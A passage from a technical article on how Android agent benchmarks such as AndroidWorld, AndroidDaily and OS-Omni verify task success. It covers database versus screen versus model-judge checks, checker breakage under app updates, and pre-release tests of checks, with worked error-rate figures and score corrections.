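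| Leave something on the screen | Usually nothing, but can show that the agent saved too much | Usually nothing | Confirms text and flags; misses earlier steps | Confirm the appearance; small digits are easy to misread |
| Answer a question | Supply the expected answer | Supply it for questions about settings | Supplies answers that change, such as a login code | Show which pages the agent saw; miss facts it never opened |
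| Make or edit an image | Confirm that the file exists; miss what it depicts | Nothing | Usually one node for the whole drawing | Confirm the content, subject to the judge's errors |
| Place an order with an online shop | May hold an outdated copy | Nothing | Confirms the wording of a confirmation page | Confirm that the page appeared; miss whether the shop kept the order |

A screenshot judge can misread screenshots, though it can look like the simplest choice because screenshots provide some evidence in every row.

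### Requiring both or accepting either

For AndroidWorld's task of filling in a new contact without saving it, a hybrid check would read the form on the screen and also compare the contacts database before and after the attempt:

```
filled  = name_field == name and digits(phone_field) == number
unsaved = contacts_after == contacts_before
success = filled and unsaved
```

| What the agent did | Check of the form | Check that nothing was saved | Both |
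|---|---|---|---|
| Filled in the form and stopped | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Did nothing | Fail | False pass | Fail |
| Swapped two digits of the number | Fail | False pass | Fail |
| Saved the contact, then opened it for editing | False pass | Fail | Fail |

Both conditions must hold because the instruction has two requirements and each source can be used to check only one of them. If meeting either condition were enough, an agent that did nothing would pass.

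When two sources test the same fact, such as whether the 10:30 alarm is on, the task author can choose whether to require both checks to pass. If each check wrongly passes 10% of failed attempts and wrongly fails 5% of successful ones, and their errors are independent, requiring both gives a false pass in only 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of failed attempts. But a correct attempt then fails if either check is wrong.

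| Rule | False passes per 1,000 failed attempts | False fails per 1,000 successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 100 | 50 |
| Both must pass | 10 | 97 or 98 |
| Either is enough | 190 | 2 or 3 |

Which rule is better depends on how often the agent succeeds. If an agent actually completes 10% of 1,000 attempts, requiring both sources to show success gives about 19 wrong verdicts, while accepting either gives about 171. If it completes 80%, requiring both gives about 80 wrong verdicts and accepting either gives about 40. So a rule that worked well for agents in 2024 may work badly for today's agents.

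These figures are too optimistic if the two checks tend to fail together. For instance, if the set-up code calculates the wrong time for the alarm, the database check and the screen check will both look for that wrong time, so combining them doesn't help. When only one check is wrong, the disagreement is worth recording so that the author knows which attempts to look at by hand.

### One success condition in 52 apps

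The best source also depends on the app. AnyAppBench, from *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (September 2026), has ten app categories, such as calendars and maps, with ten task templates in each. Every template runs in every app in its category, so the 52 apps give 520 task-app pairs. Eleven of the apps and the goals of 48 templates come from AndroidWorld.

The benchmark keeps a pair only if it meets four conditions:

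- The app supports the same user goal.
- A checker written for that app can test the same success condition.
- Set-up, attempt and check all run from start to finish in the shared software.
- A person can complete the task with the six actions available to the agent: tap, long press, swipe, type, press a key and wait.

In every clock app, the task "set an alarm for 6:00 PM" succeeds if there is an enabled alarm at that time. Two of the apps save their alarms and timers where the checker can read them. The others only show them on the screen, so their checkers read the screen.

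The benchmark's appendix labels each of the 100 templates by the evidence its checkers use. Counting the labels gives 56 stored-state checks, 28 screen checks and 16 hybrid checks:

| Category | Apps | Stored state | Screen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To-do lists | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Notes | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Finance | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Music | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Calendar | 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Text messages | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
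| Files | 5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Maps | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Contacts | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Clock | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 52 | 56 | 28 | 16 |

The hybrid count overstates how often a checker combines two kinds of evidence, because the label also covers templates like the alarm one, where the source varies from app to app. The screen count is also broad, since it includes goals such as finding the events on a given date, which AndroidWorld poses as questions for the agent to answer in words. The labels are more reliable for messages, files, maps, contacts and clocks, because the researchers compared those with the checking code. They took the rest from their list of templates.

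Agents did worse in the benchmark's new apps than in AndroidWorld's. Of the 13 agents tested, 11 worked without a second model to locate the buttons. Those 11 completed an average of 38.7% of tasks in AndroidWorld's apps and 27.3% in the new ones. Each new app also came with new checking code, so some of the difference could come from checkers failing tasks that agents had completed. The benchmark's listed limitations include checkers that miss acceptable solutions.

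Scores for individual apps can suggest whether the checker or the agent is at fault. In the music app SicMu Neo, all 13 agents passed exactly 3 of their 15 attempts at tasks taken from AndroidWorld. The identical scores could mean that one task is easy in that app and the others nearly impossible, or that a faulty checker returned the same result whatever the agent did. In the clock app Chrono, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored zero on its own, but with a second model choosing where to tap, it passed every attempt at the AndroidWorld tasks. The checkers can evidently recognise success in Chrono, so the zero probably reflects a problem with how the agent tapped the screen.

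Human reviewers examined 559 attempts from across the benchmark that the checkers had marked as failed. They suspected that the app, the emulator, the network or the checker had caused 62 of these failures, but nobody inspected the stored data to confirm this. Because the reviewers saw only failed attempts, they could not have found any false passes.

### How OS-Omni chooses evidence for each app

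OS-Omni, from November 2026, has 300 tasks: 48 on each of six platforms, including Android, and 12 that combine a phone with a computer. Shen and colleagues did not use the same source of evidence for every Android app.

| Android app | What the checker reads |
|---|---|
| K-9 Mail, Delta Chat | Messages in the app's data or on a local mail service |
| Fossify Calendar, Contacts, Tasks.org | Saved events, contacts and tasks, adjusted for the phone's time zone where needed |
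| Markor, Material Files, Fossify Gallery | Files that should exist and files that should not |
| LibreOffice Viewer | The contents of the saved document |
| Oinkoin, an expense app | A copy of its database, obtained with root access |
| OpenShop, a replacement shopping app | The cart and orders in the app's local storage |
| Calculator, Clock | The accessibility tree, changes between screenshots, or the current app screen |
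| Settings | Device state reported through adb |

A row marked "sent" on the phone does not prove that the message arrived, but a checker can confirm this through the local mail service, which the benchmark controls.

OS-Omni's replacement apps all start from fixed data, and those that depend on dates use a fixed date. OpenBank, for example, always treats 1 June 2026 as today. The apps also log business events, such as a submitted transfer. In one failed attempt, an agent made the same transfer twice. A checker that looked only for a matching transfer would have passed this attempt, but the log contains both transfers.

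OS-Omni's checkers can return "undetermined" or "error" as well as pass or fail. For the few tasks where code cannot cover every acceptable result, a reviewer examines the screenshots, actions and final files. A reviewer who overrules the automatic verdict must record which final state they accepted and why the check was inadequate. Reviewers may not use this process to turn ordinary agent failures into passes.

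With 48 Android tasks, one wrong verdict changes a score by 2.1 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 81.3% of the tasks, four points ahead of the next model, so two wrong verdicts could close the gap.

### Apps whose data is out of reach

Most shops, banks and taxi services keep their main records on their own servers, and some banking apps refuse to run on a phone with root access. Live services would be awkward to test even if a checker could read everything, because the agent needs a logged-in account and nobody can reset a completed purchase before the next attempt.

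MobileWorld gets around this by running the servers itself. The social network Mastodon, for example, publishes its server software, so a benchmark can run a Mastodon server, connect the phone app to it, and look up a post or a profile picture there. The server's data is strong evidence because it shows what the service accepted, not only what the phone displayed. But this method requires server software that the benchmark can run, which rules out most commercial services.

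Other researchers build imitations of commercial apps. Wu and colleagues' MobileGym includes 12. In October 2026, *OpenMobile-2* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues) added 35 more, for uses such as travel, shopping and finance, to create MobileGym++. Its benchmark has 215 tasks, 106 of which involve more than one app. Every task ends in a change to an app's business data, such as an order or an itinerary. The checker compares that data before and after the task, and ignores the screenshots and the agent's route.

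To make the imitations convincing, the developers started from the structure of each real app's data and the actions it allows. Annotators then compared each copy with the live app and corrected it. Before anyone wrote tasks, the developers replayed each app's main functions to confirm that every step changed the data as intended. This check is useful for any benchmark of this kind, because app data can't show whether an agent paid if the simulated "Pay" button doesn't record the payment.

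Task success can be checked exactly in a simulated app, but the result applies only to the simulation. The real app may have different menus next month, or advertisements that cover the button the agent needs. There is some evidence that skills learned in simulation carry over to real apps. After training on MobileGym++ and Android emulators, Yan and colleagues' agent improved from 31.9 to 59.6 on SPA-Bench, which uses real phones. This supports using simulated apps for training, but it doesn't show that an agent would complete the same share of tasks in a simulated app as in the real one, which a benchmark score based on simulated apps would require.

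### Judging from recorded steps and screenshots

A benchmark that uses real commercial apps has to check success from what the agent did and saw. SPA-Bench (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2025) does this for 340 tasks in English and Chinese. Yan and colleagues report that SPA-Bench covers 58 commercial apps, compared with four in MobileWorld. *AndroidDaily* (May 2026) covers 94.

AndroidDaily's judge, GRADE, receives the recording and written guidelines for each task. The guidelines state what the agent must do, how good any text or image it produces must be, and what it must not do. A vision-language model first goes through the recording step by step and notes relevant facts, such as a price that appeared on only one page. It then compares its notes with the guidelines. If the user asked only to preview a payment and the agent completed it, the attempt fails even if the last screen shows the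 right order.

To measure GRADE's accuracy, the researchers compared it with human verdicts on 879 attempts, which reviewers had corrected over three rounds. With Gemini 3 Pro as the underlying model, GRADE agreed with the reviewers 87.4% of the time. The reviewers had marked 666 of the attempts as failures, so a program that failed everything would have agreed 75.8% of the time. The researchers also tried four other models under the same guidelines:

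| Model inside GRADE | Agreement with reviewers | False passes | False fails | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.4% | 86 | 25 | 31.2% |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 84.2% | 121 | 18 | 35.9% |
| Seed1.8 | 83.7% | 105 | 38 | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.6% | 151 | 20 | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 279 | 23 | 53.4% |

Reviewers put the success rate at 24.2%, so all five models overestimated it. Even with Gemini 3 Pro, 86 of 274 passes (31%) were false. In most false passes, the model missed a small visual detail, such as the wrong item in a list, in an attempt that otherwise looked right. A newer model might well miss fewer such details, but the judge's accuracy would need to be measured again after any change of model.

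Readers also cannot simply correct the published scores for these errors. With Gemini 3 Pro, GRADE passed 12.9% of the attempts that the reviewers had failed. If that rate applied to every agent, an agent that never succeeded would score about 13%. MAI-UI-8B scored only 9.7% on AndroidDaily, so either the rate must vary by agent or the 879 attempts must differ from the rest.

A smaller test used 100 attempts that were hard to judge by eye. GRADE matched the expert verdicts on 73. Five people without special training, given the same guidelines, matched between 56 and 67. Without the guidelines, they agreed with one another more often but with the experts less often, because they tended to accept the same failed attempts that looked plausible. A benchmark that validates its judge against a few casual reviewers could therefore overestimate the judge's accuracy.

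#### Using a model only where code falls short

*VenusBench-Mobile* (Gong, Cai and colleagues, April 2026) uses code to check 59 of its 149 tasks and a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, to check the 90 that require judging an image or the meaning of a reply. The tasks use 27 open-source apps, so stored state is usually available.

The model has seven sets of instructions. Three cover text: short factual answers, explanations of how to use an app, and refusals of impossible requests. If the correct answer is "Pro Expense", the model should accept "Expense" but reject "Pro Expense, Markor and Calendar", so an agent can't pass by listing every possibility. In the fourth, the model compares the agent's last screenshot with a picture of the page the user wanted, ignoring details like the clock. The other three cover videos, drawings and edited photos, which have no single correct image.

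In one editing task, the agent must open a photo of fruit and circle the banana in red. A model can check whether the circle is around the banana or all the fruit. The instruction also tells the agent to stay on the screen afterwards so that the result is still visible to the judge.

Gong and colleagues illustrate each kind of judgement with examples but don't report how often the judgements agree with those of human reviewers. The agreement rate matters because the scores are low. Two of the agents each completed only 10 of the 149 tasks, so three false passes would make up 30% of either agent's score.

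#### The case for these judges

The strongest argument for judging from recordings is that it covers more apps. A judge that is right 87% of the time on a real taxi app can be a better guide to how an agent would book a taxi than a perfect check on an open-source note-taking app. Adding an app is also easier, because the author writes guidelines in ordinary language and doesn't have to work out how the app stores its data.

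Recordings can also reveal mistakes that the final state hides, but they are less reliable for explaining failures. In AnyAppBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted failed attempts into six causes and matched the human label for 45.1% of the 559 failed attempts that people had reviewed. The match rate rose to 75.3% when it only had to separate bad planning or misreading the interface from all other causes.

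These benchmarks don't compare state checks and recording judges on the same attempts, so it remains unclear which makes fewer mistakes. AndroidDaily can't make the comparison because it has no access to the apps' data. VenusBench-Mobile uses code to check some tasks and a model to judge the others. AnyAppBench shows its model only attempts that the checker has already marked as failed, and tells it not to question that verdict. Yan and colleagues used both methods to select training examples, but they applied the model to attempts on emulators and code to attempts in simulated apps. Running GRADE on MobileGym++ recordings would allow this comparison, particularly if people reviewed every attempt on which the two verdicts differed.

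## Keeping checks working when apps and Android change

A checker's author learns where an app stores its events, or which label marks a button, from one version of the app on one version of Android. An update can change either the location or the label. For example, a redesign of the Google Clock timer replaced the letters h, m and s with the words "Hours", "Minutes" and "Seconds", and replaced an icon with a button reading "Start", according to 9to5Google's *Google Clock rolls out redesign of Timers with presets on Android*.

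In H Company's recording of the AndroidWorld timer task, the old screen shows "00h 00m 00s". A checker that extracts the time with the pattern `(\d+)h (\d+)m (\d+)s` would probably find no match on the new screen. A checker that looks for the content description "Start" could miss a button that now has the word in its text attribute. Either checker would then fail every agent, including those that set the timer correctly.

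### Loud and silent faults

A fault is loud if the checker stops with an error, and silent if the checker still returns a verdict but the data it reads no longer means what the checker's author assumed.

| What the update changes | Possible loud sign | Possible silent result |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a table or column | SQLite reports "no such table" or "no such column" | The old table remains but the app no longer uses it, so correct attempts fail |
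| Unit of a stored time | None | The numbers don't match, so correct attempts fail |
| Location of a file | The checker cannot open the file | A check that the file is absent passes every agent |
| Preference key or storage format | The XML parser reports an error | The checker reads an old value, or takes a missing key to mean the default |
| Label or resource identifier | The code stops because it cannot find the element | A check that some text has gone passes every agent |
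| Layout of a screen | Usually none | The checker reads a different element |

Faults that raise an error are easier to repair because the message usually points to the cause. But if a checker catches every error and returns 0, a renamed column in the calendar app's database can be mistaken for the agent failing to use the calendar.

A change of units can break the set-up code as well as the check. The budget meeting from the earlier example starts at 1697810400, in seconds. If an update switched the app to milliseconds, a correct attempt would store 1697810400000 and fail the old check. For a task that edits or deletes the meeting, the old set-up code would still insert 1697810400. The app would read that number as 15:36 on 20 January 1970, and an agent looking at October 2023 would not find the event.

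Deletion tasks are particularly prone to false passes. In Rawles and colleagues' task list, 20 of the 116 templates require the agent to delete something. Suppose an update moves a note-taking app's notes from a folder into a database, but the set-up code still puts the target note in the folder. If the app imports the note when it opens and then empties the folder, the checker finds no file and passes an agent that did nothing. If the app ignores the folder, the note never appears on screen, so no agent can delete it and every attempt fails.

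Checks that identify an element by its position can also fail silently. In *Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 13 cases in which an app update made a testing agent's saved directions out of date. In one camera app, the update from version 1.2.0 to 1.3.0 put a new preview control where the button for switching cameras had been. In the office app WPS, a saved position that used to select summary reports selected ledger templates instead. Both positions still had something to tap, so there was no error.

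### Freezing the phone

AndroidWorld avoids most of these faults by keeping the phone the same. It specifies a Pixel 6 emulator with Android 13 and gives everyone the same installation packages for its open-source apps. These were the newest versions on F-Droid, a repository of open-source apps, when the benchmark was built. Built-in apps such as Clock and Contacts come with the Android image, so using the same image keeps their versions the same too.

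AndroidLab packages whole virtual phones that already contain app histories and offline data. This leaves less for the set-up code to do, but replacing one app requires building and testing a new virtual phone image.

The benchmark's own software can also change. According to AndroidWorld's entries on Ecosyste.ms, its maintainers documented a compatibility problem with some versions of Protocol Buffers, a library for structured data. Benchmark builders can prevent such problems with a container, which packages a program with the exact libraries it needs.

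Rawles and colleagues instruct users to download the current version of the code rather than a numbered release, so two laboratories can run identical apps with different checkers. On 18 November 2024, the maintainers also reset each task's step limit to about twice the average number of steps a person needs, so scores from before and after that date are not strictly comparable. Midscene changed some checkers in its own copy but listed the affected tasks, so readers can judge the effect.

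The same version of an app can behave differently on two phones. Google Clock 9.0 can show a running timer on the lock screen, but PhoneArena's *Update to the Google Clock app* explains that Google also has to switch the feature on from its servers. Android Authority's *Google Clock finally supports Live Updates for stopwatch and timer* (2026) warns that some users could get it long after others. Recording the version number is therefore not enough for an app like this. If the tasks don't need the internet, keeping the emulator offline prevents such changes.

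A benchmark can also check before each attempt that it is using the intended phone. *AppEval* (2026), which tests whether language models can repair faulty apps, checks the processor type and the API level, the number developers use to identify an Android version. It then removes old app packages, installs fresh ones and clears their data.

### A trial on Android 12

Rawles and colleagues tested how much the phone affects an agent's success by running AndroidWorld on a Pixel 5 with Android 12. The agent completed 33 of 116 tasks (28.4%), compared with an average of 29.0% across runs with three random seeds on the standard phone. They concluded that the different layouts affected the agent's performance about as much as a change of seed did.

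That is reasonable evidence about the agent, but it doesn't show that the checkers worked on Android 12. Suppose the older version had made 10 of the 116 checks return failure every time. An agent that completes 29% of tasks would have passed only about three of those 10, so its score would fall by about 2.5 percentage points. Scores from the three seeds differed by up to 6.9 points, enough to hide that drop. An agent that completes 90% of tasks would lose about nine passes, or 7.8 points, so the same fault would be much easier to notice today, although new false passes on other tasks could still cancel out the loss.

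The trial also changed less than app updates would. Settings, Clock, Camera, Chrome, Contacts and Files account for about 30 of the tasks. Most of the others depend on open-source apps, whose versions AndroidWorld keeps fixed separately from the Android version. A person could test the checkers directly by completing every task on both phones and comparing the results. Any task that passed on Android 13 and failed on Android 12 would need investigation.

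### What AndroidWorld's maintainers repaired

Work on AndroidWorld's checks continued after the apps were frozen. The Ecosyste.ms entries, which cover a few months around the end of 2024, include three particularly relevant changes.

One AndroidWorld change is titled "Relax the checking of stop watch to handle alternate screen representation". AndroidWorld checks its two stopwatch tasks through on-screen elements, and the old check evidently rejected a display that it should have accepted. An app can therefore show the same state in more than one way, even without an update. A relaxed check could also accept the wrong state, so after such a change the maintainer should confirm that a running stopwatch still fails the task "Pause the stopwatch" and that a paused one still fails "Run the stopwatch".

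Another change is a "Bug fix for audio recorder task eval". Both audio recorder tasks are checked by looking for files, so checks that read stored state still needed repairs. The entries also include fixes for OsmAnd, a maps app whose three tasks are also checked using files. The titles don't include causes, but an app update is unlikely because the app versions are fixed. A mistake in the original code or an unforeseen file is more likely.

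The maintainers also removed AndroidWorld's API-level check. Such a check can warn the user or stop the run when the phone has the wrong version of Android, but it also makes it harder to use another version on purpose. At about the same time, they were working on support for real phones, which run many versions, and this may be why they removed it. The instructions still tell users to choose API level 33 (Android 13). Without the check, someone who overlooks that line could get a normal-looking score from a phone on which nobody has tested the checkers.

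### Does stored state outlast the screen?

Rawles and colleagues describe system state as "much more durable than matching superficial UI changes". They don't test this claim, but there is a good argument for it. Developers can reword a button whenever they like, while an update that made a user's old appointments unreadable would be a serious fault.

Screens change often. Of the 13 cases that Liu and colleagues examined, nine were altered labels in the settings of six Fossify apps, a family of open-source tools. A checker that searched for the old labels would miss all nine. In a file manager, the "Save as" command moved into a menu, and the search app Baidu added an introductory page before its search box. However, Liu and colleagues selected these cases because something had changed, so the cases can't show how often updates break checks. They also recorded only the interface, so a comparison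 with stored data isn't possible.

Apps also change how they store data. Google's guide to the Room database library says developers will need to modify tables as they add features. Its advice on migration, or converting old data to a new layout, is about preserving what the user saved and does not require keeping the old table or column names. After a successful migration, the user might see the same calendar as before, while a checker that queries the old column gets an error.

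Developers normally raise an app's database version number when the database layout changes, so the number gives some idea of how often this happens. Thunderbird's *Database Migration Checklist* requires an increase of exactly one for every such change in the email app. In one copy of Simple Calendar's code, a code change titled *Clean up gradle deprecation warnings* includes a description of database version 8. If the numbering started at 1 and rose one step at a time, the layout had changed seven times by then.

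An update can also move an app's data to a different kind of storage. In an app for subscribing to online calendars, whose code e Foundation hosts, one update moved the subscriptions from Android's shared calendar storage to the app's own database. The app moves them when it synchronises, so a checker that ran just after the update could still find everything in the old storage. Mora and Hirner added a column to control the migration and tested upgrades from two earlier versions, partly to make sure that the app did not move anything twice. If the list of subscriptions looked the same throughout, a check of the on-screen text would keep working while a check of the old storage failed.

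An update can change what gets stored even if the tables stay the same. NewReleases' *github FossifyOrg/Calendar 1.6.2* lists several corrections of this kind in Fossify Calendar:

- Editing one occurrence of a repeating event no longer creates a duplicate.
- Dragging an event now moves it, where previously the app made a copy.
- Pressing Back no longer discards an edit without warning.

In the earlier version of the app, an agent that dragged an event to Friday would have left the original behind. A strict comparison of rows would have found two events and failed the agent, even though it had done what a user would do. After the update, the same gesture would pass. Both results are correct, but a researcher who saw only the scores might attribute the improvement to the agent instead of the app.

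It is plausible that stored-state checks keep working longer than screen checks, but no published study appears to have compared how often each breaks over the same series of updates. Any advantage probably depends on who else relies on the data. Android's shared calendar and message stores have documented columns that many apps use, so Google has a strong reason to keep them stable. Photos and text notes in shared folders also have to remain readable by other programs. Developers can change an app's private tables more freely, because only the app itself needs to read them.

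A checker should therefore use a documented interface where one exists. Gu and colleagues similarly advise their command-line agents to query the source that another program would read after a change, such as a system service, instead of the underlying row. If the two disagree, they go by the service's value.

### Moving a check to a new version

An upgrade is safest when the old and new versions are both available, because the author can then compare them directly.

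**Record the versions.** For each attempt, the benchmark should save the app's package name and version, the API level, the phone model, the database version and the exact version of the benchmark's code. Most of this takes one command per item:

```
adb shell dumpsys package org.fossify.calendar | grep version
adb shell getprop ro.build.version.sdk
sqlite3 events.db "PRAGMA user_version;"
```

The last command prints the database version that Android's standard tools store inside the file.

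**Comparing the storage.** Room can export a file that describes a database, including its version number, the SQL command that creates each table, and an identity hash, a short code calculated from the layout. If an app's developers publish these files, comparing two of them shows every renamed table and column. Otherwise, the author can run `.schema` on both databases. Neither method can show a change from seconds to milliseconds, because the column may keep its name and still hold a whole number.

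**Testing on known results.** After an app or Android update, the benchmark author should complete the task by hand and run the old check on the result. The check should also be run on an untouched phone and on a near miss, such as an event on the wrong day. If it gives all three the same verdict, it is probably reading outdated data. Running it on a database saved from the old version shows only that it can still read old data. For checks that use the screen, the author also has to capture new accessibility trees.

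**Keep one adapter for each version.** An adapter is the part of the checker that knows where an app keeps its data and converts it to a common form, such as a title with a start and end in UTC seconds. The success condition can then stay the same, as it does across the different apps in AnyAppBench. *AppEval* uses a similar division, with shared steps for every platform and an adapter for each platform's own tools. For the calendar, the choice of adapter could be:

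```
key     = (package, app_version, api_level, database_version)
adapter = adapters.get(key)
if adapter is None:
    return "cannot check"
return event_exists(adapter.read_events(), expected)
```

**Benchmarks should report "cannot check" separately from failure.** If the checker does not recognize an app or Android version, it cannot judge the agent's attempt and should not score it as zero. Suppose that out of 116 attempts, 70 pass, 40 fail and six cannot be checked. Counting those six as failures gives a success rate of 60.3%. Leaving them out gives 63.6%, but that could be misleading if they were unusually hard or easy. It is safest to report the number of unchecked attempts and the full range of possible success rates, from 60.3% to 65.5%.

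Liu and colleagues propose a comparable rule for an agent's saved directions. When the app version changes, an entry becomes "suspect", and the agent may use it again only after confirming it on the current screen. If the confirmation fails, the entry becomes "stale" and the agent no longer receives it as advice. The rule would suit screen selectors in a checker well, although the available software does not implement all of it.

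When a check turns out to be wrong, its author can use saved evidence to correct earlier scores without running the agents again. This requires the final database with its write-ahead log, any relevant files, the accessibility tree, and the adapter for the version that the agent used. *AppEval* saves the evidence from each attempt in a new folder and never overwrites a failed attempt. The benchmark should publish the old and new verdicts together so that readers can tell whether a score changed because the check was corrected or because the agent improved.

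### Frozen apps and current apps

The longer a benchmark keeps its apps frozen, the less they resemble the ones people use. AndroidWorld uses Simple Calendar Pro, while the newer OS-Omni uses Fossify Calendar, which appears to continue the same code. Fossify's repository contains files dating back to 2018, and developers were still changing it in November 2025.

F-Droid's *log for org.fossify.calendar:8* (2025) gives Fossify Calendar's package name as `org.fossify.calendar`, while its *log for com.simplemobiletools.calendar.pro:208* (2021) gives the older app's as `com.simplemobiletools.calendar.pro`. A checker written for the older app would therefore look in the wrong directory for Fossify's data. If only Fossify were installed, that directory would not exist and the query would return an error. If both apps were installed, the checker would read the older app's unchanged database and,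 without any error, fail every agent that added its event in Fossify.

The app's wording also differs. Version 1.9.0 replaced "event types" with "calendars" and renamed the built-in "Regular event" calendar "Local calendar", according to NewReleases' *github FossifyOrg/Calendar 1.9.0*. An instruction that mentions event types would confuse an agent in that version even if the checker worked correctly. AndroidWorld's file tasks have a similar weakness because their instructions refer to the "sdk_gphone_x86_64 storage area", which is named after a particular emulator image. A user's own phone would show a different name.

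A benchmark that reuses another's apps can also inherit their frozen versions. Gong and colleagues built VenusBench-Mobile on all 20 of AndroidWorld's apps and added seven. Reusing the apps saved much of the work of set-up and checking, but the two seemingly separate benchmarks now share many of the same old screens. *AppEval*, by comparison, used API level 35, two levels above AndroidWorld's.

Using current apps may change results only modestly over a short period. *MobileBench-OL* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese apps, lists the version of each of its 80 apps so that other researchers can install the same ones. It reports that agents' performance changed by no more than 5% with the latest versions two months later. As with the Android 12 trial, this figure does not separate changes in the agents' success from errors in the checks. Two months is also short compared with the years researchers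 have used AndroidWorld.

Frozen apps are better for comparing agents, because updates cannot change the scores. They are a poor guide to how well an agent would work on a new phone. A benchmark could serve both purposes by keeping its frozen set and adding a second set with current apps, which its maintainers update once or twice a year. At each update, they could run the same few agents on the old and new versions and have a person review every task on which the verdicts differ. The review would show how much of the change in score came from agents struggling with the new screens and how much came from broken checks.

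## Testing checks and measuring how often they are wrong

A check can be wrong when its benchmark is released, before any app has changed. If the author tests it only on the result they had in mind while writing it, it will probably return the right verdict, and the errors will appear later when an agent does something else.

### Five tests before release

One of AndroidWorld's tasks is to delete every recipe that uses a given ingredient. Favreau, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?*, found a fault in its check while testing Minitap, an agent they had built. The check converts each recipe's directions to lower case before searching them, but it leaves the ingredient as it is. Eight of the 120 possible ingredients contain a capital letter. If one of them were "Parmesan", the search would fail like this:

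```
"Parmesan" in "stir in the parmesan"     # False
```

The check would find no recipe that uses Parmesan, so it would require the agent to delete nothing. Suppose that three of the ten recipes on the phone use it. The author could run these tests before release:

| Test | Right verdict | Verdict of the faulty check |
|---|---|---|
| A person follows the instruction and deletes the three recipes | Pass | False fail |
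| A script with a reference solution deletes the same three | Pass | False fail |
| Nobody does anything | Fail | False pass |
| Near miss: somebody deletes only two of the three | Fail | Fail |
| Near miss: somebody deletes the three and one other | Fail | Fail |
| Valid alternative: somebody deletes the three by another route in the app | Pass | False fail |

A person testing a check by hand should work from the instruction alone, because someone who has read the checking code will tend to produce whatever the code accepts. A hand-run test also covers the set-up, the app and the timing, which is one reason that *Same Tasks, Different Apps* keeps a task in an app only if a person can finish it there.

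The hand-run test is worth repeating with the agent's software connected. In AndroidWorld's task of filling in a contact without saving it, the check reads the form from the accessibility tree. Favreau and colleagues found that the tool their agent used to control the screen emptied that tree, so the task scored zero whatever the agent did. They changed their software to refresh the connection before scoring and ran the task again.

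A reference script is useful because it can run many times. Eight of the 120 ingredients have a capital letter, so a single test with a random ingredient has a 6.7% chance of drawing one. It would take 44 random tests to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one, so running the script once for each of the 120 ingredients is better.

The script can also show whether a check works on a particular phone. Favreau and colleagues ran most tasks on Android 14, where the Clock app has one element labelled "Stopwatch". The check for a paused stopwatch requires two such elements, and all 24 attempts failed. Scripted tests showed that the task could pass on AndroidWorld's standard emulator, so the researchers moved it there for their final evaluation.

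Near misses take more thought to design than the do-nothing test. A good method is to start from a correct result and change one fact at a time, so that each requirement in the instruction has an attempt that breaks only that requirement. If a check uses stored data, its author can edit a copy of the database instead of operating the phone, though this tests only the comparison.

Valid alternatives are the hardest to prepare, because the author has to think of results that other people would consider correct. Several people could do the task separately, and the author could then look into every attempt that fails the check.

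Rawles and colleagues did something like this for AndroidWorld. They split the tasks equally among six volunteers with programming skills, about 19 each. The volunteers rated each task's difficulty and length and reported any bugs, and the team fixed more than 30. That is about one bug for every four tasks, although some may have been in the instructions or set-up rather than the checks. If only one volunteer tried each task, with one set of random values, they would usually have missed a fault that affects 8 ingredients in 120.

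### Correct results that AndroidWorld rejects

Some faults survived that review. Of the five faulty templates that Zhang found, two are the maximum-brightness tasks, and the other three wrongly reject certain text or file names. In this table, the names are invented:

| Task | A correct result | What the official check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Copy marked expenses from a note | `Team lunch. Reimbursable.` | `Team lunch` |
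| Merge three notes into one called `summary` | `summary.md` | `summary` |
| Record audio as `interview.m4a` | `interview.m4a` | `interview.m4a.m4a` |

In the expense task, a Markor file lists transactions, and the ones to enter in the expense app have ". Reimbursable." at the end of their notes. An agent that copies a note exactly as written fails. The suffix could be part of the note or only a marker of which transactions to copy, so Zhang's correction accepts notes with or without it.

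In the merging task, Markor adds `.md` to a new file by default, but the check looks for a name with no extension. The corrected check also accepts `.md` and `.txt` if the content is right. In the audio task, the requested name already has its extension, but the check adds a second one.

Since two of the faulty checks concern extensions, some of the wrong file extensions that lowered AndroidWorld's human score may have been correct results.

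#### The effect on scores

Zhang tested eleven agents on all 116 templates with three random seeds, which gives 348 attempts per agent. The five faulty templates account for 15 of those attempts. The corrections turned 12 failures into passes for Minitap and 6 for ScopeAct, Zhang's own agent. At least one agent gained nothing. The effect of a faulty check therefore depends heavily on how an agent does the task, so adding the same number of points to every score wouldn't correct for it.

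Minitap's gain was 3.4 percentage points. When agents had up to 100 actions per task, the two highest scores were:

| Agent | Official checks | Corrected checks |
|---|---|---|
| ScopeAct | 329 passes (94.5%) | 335 passes (96.3%) |
| Minitap | 311 passes (89.4%) | 323 passes (92.8%) |
| Difference | 18 passes (5.2 points) | 12 passes (3.4 points) |

Minitap's official total can be calculated from its corrected score and its 12 changed results. The corrections reduced ScopeAct's lead by a third, which is some evidence that Zhang did not choose them to favour ScopeAct. They may also have changed which agent came second. MobileWorld PE, another agent in the study, had 318 passes after correction. If it gained six or fewer passes from the corrections, it was ahead of Minitap under the official checks.

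Zhang used only the original checks under AndroidWorld's official step limits. ScopeAct scored 81.0% and M3A, an agent from AndroidWorld's developers, scored 79.3%. The difference is six attempts, so corrected checks could change which agent ranks higher here too.

Zhang's corrected checker passes an attempt if either the official check or the correction accepts it. The correction can therefore overturn failures but not passes. Attempts that wrongly passed the official check still pass, so the corrected scores could be too high.

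### A perfect score with faulty checks

Favreau and colleagues report that Minitap passed 100% of AndroidWorld tasks, and an earlier version of their paper had "perfect accuracy" in its title. They scored every attempt with the official checks, without corrections. It seems odd that any agent could pass every task this way if five of those checks reject correct results.

The 100% is a pass@3 score, meaning the share of tasks that the agent passed at least once in three attempts. The same 348 attempts also give two lower figures:

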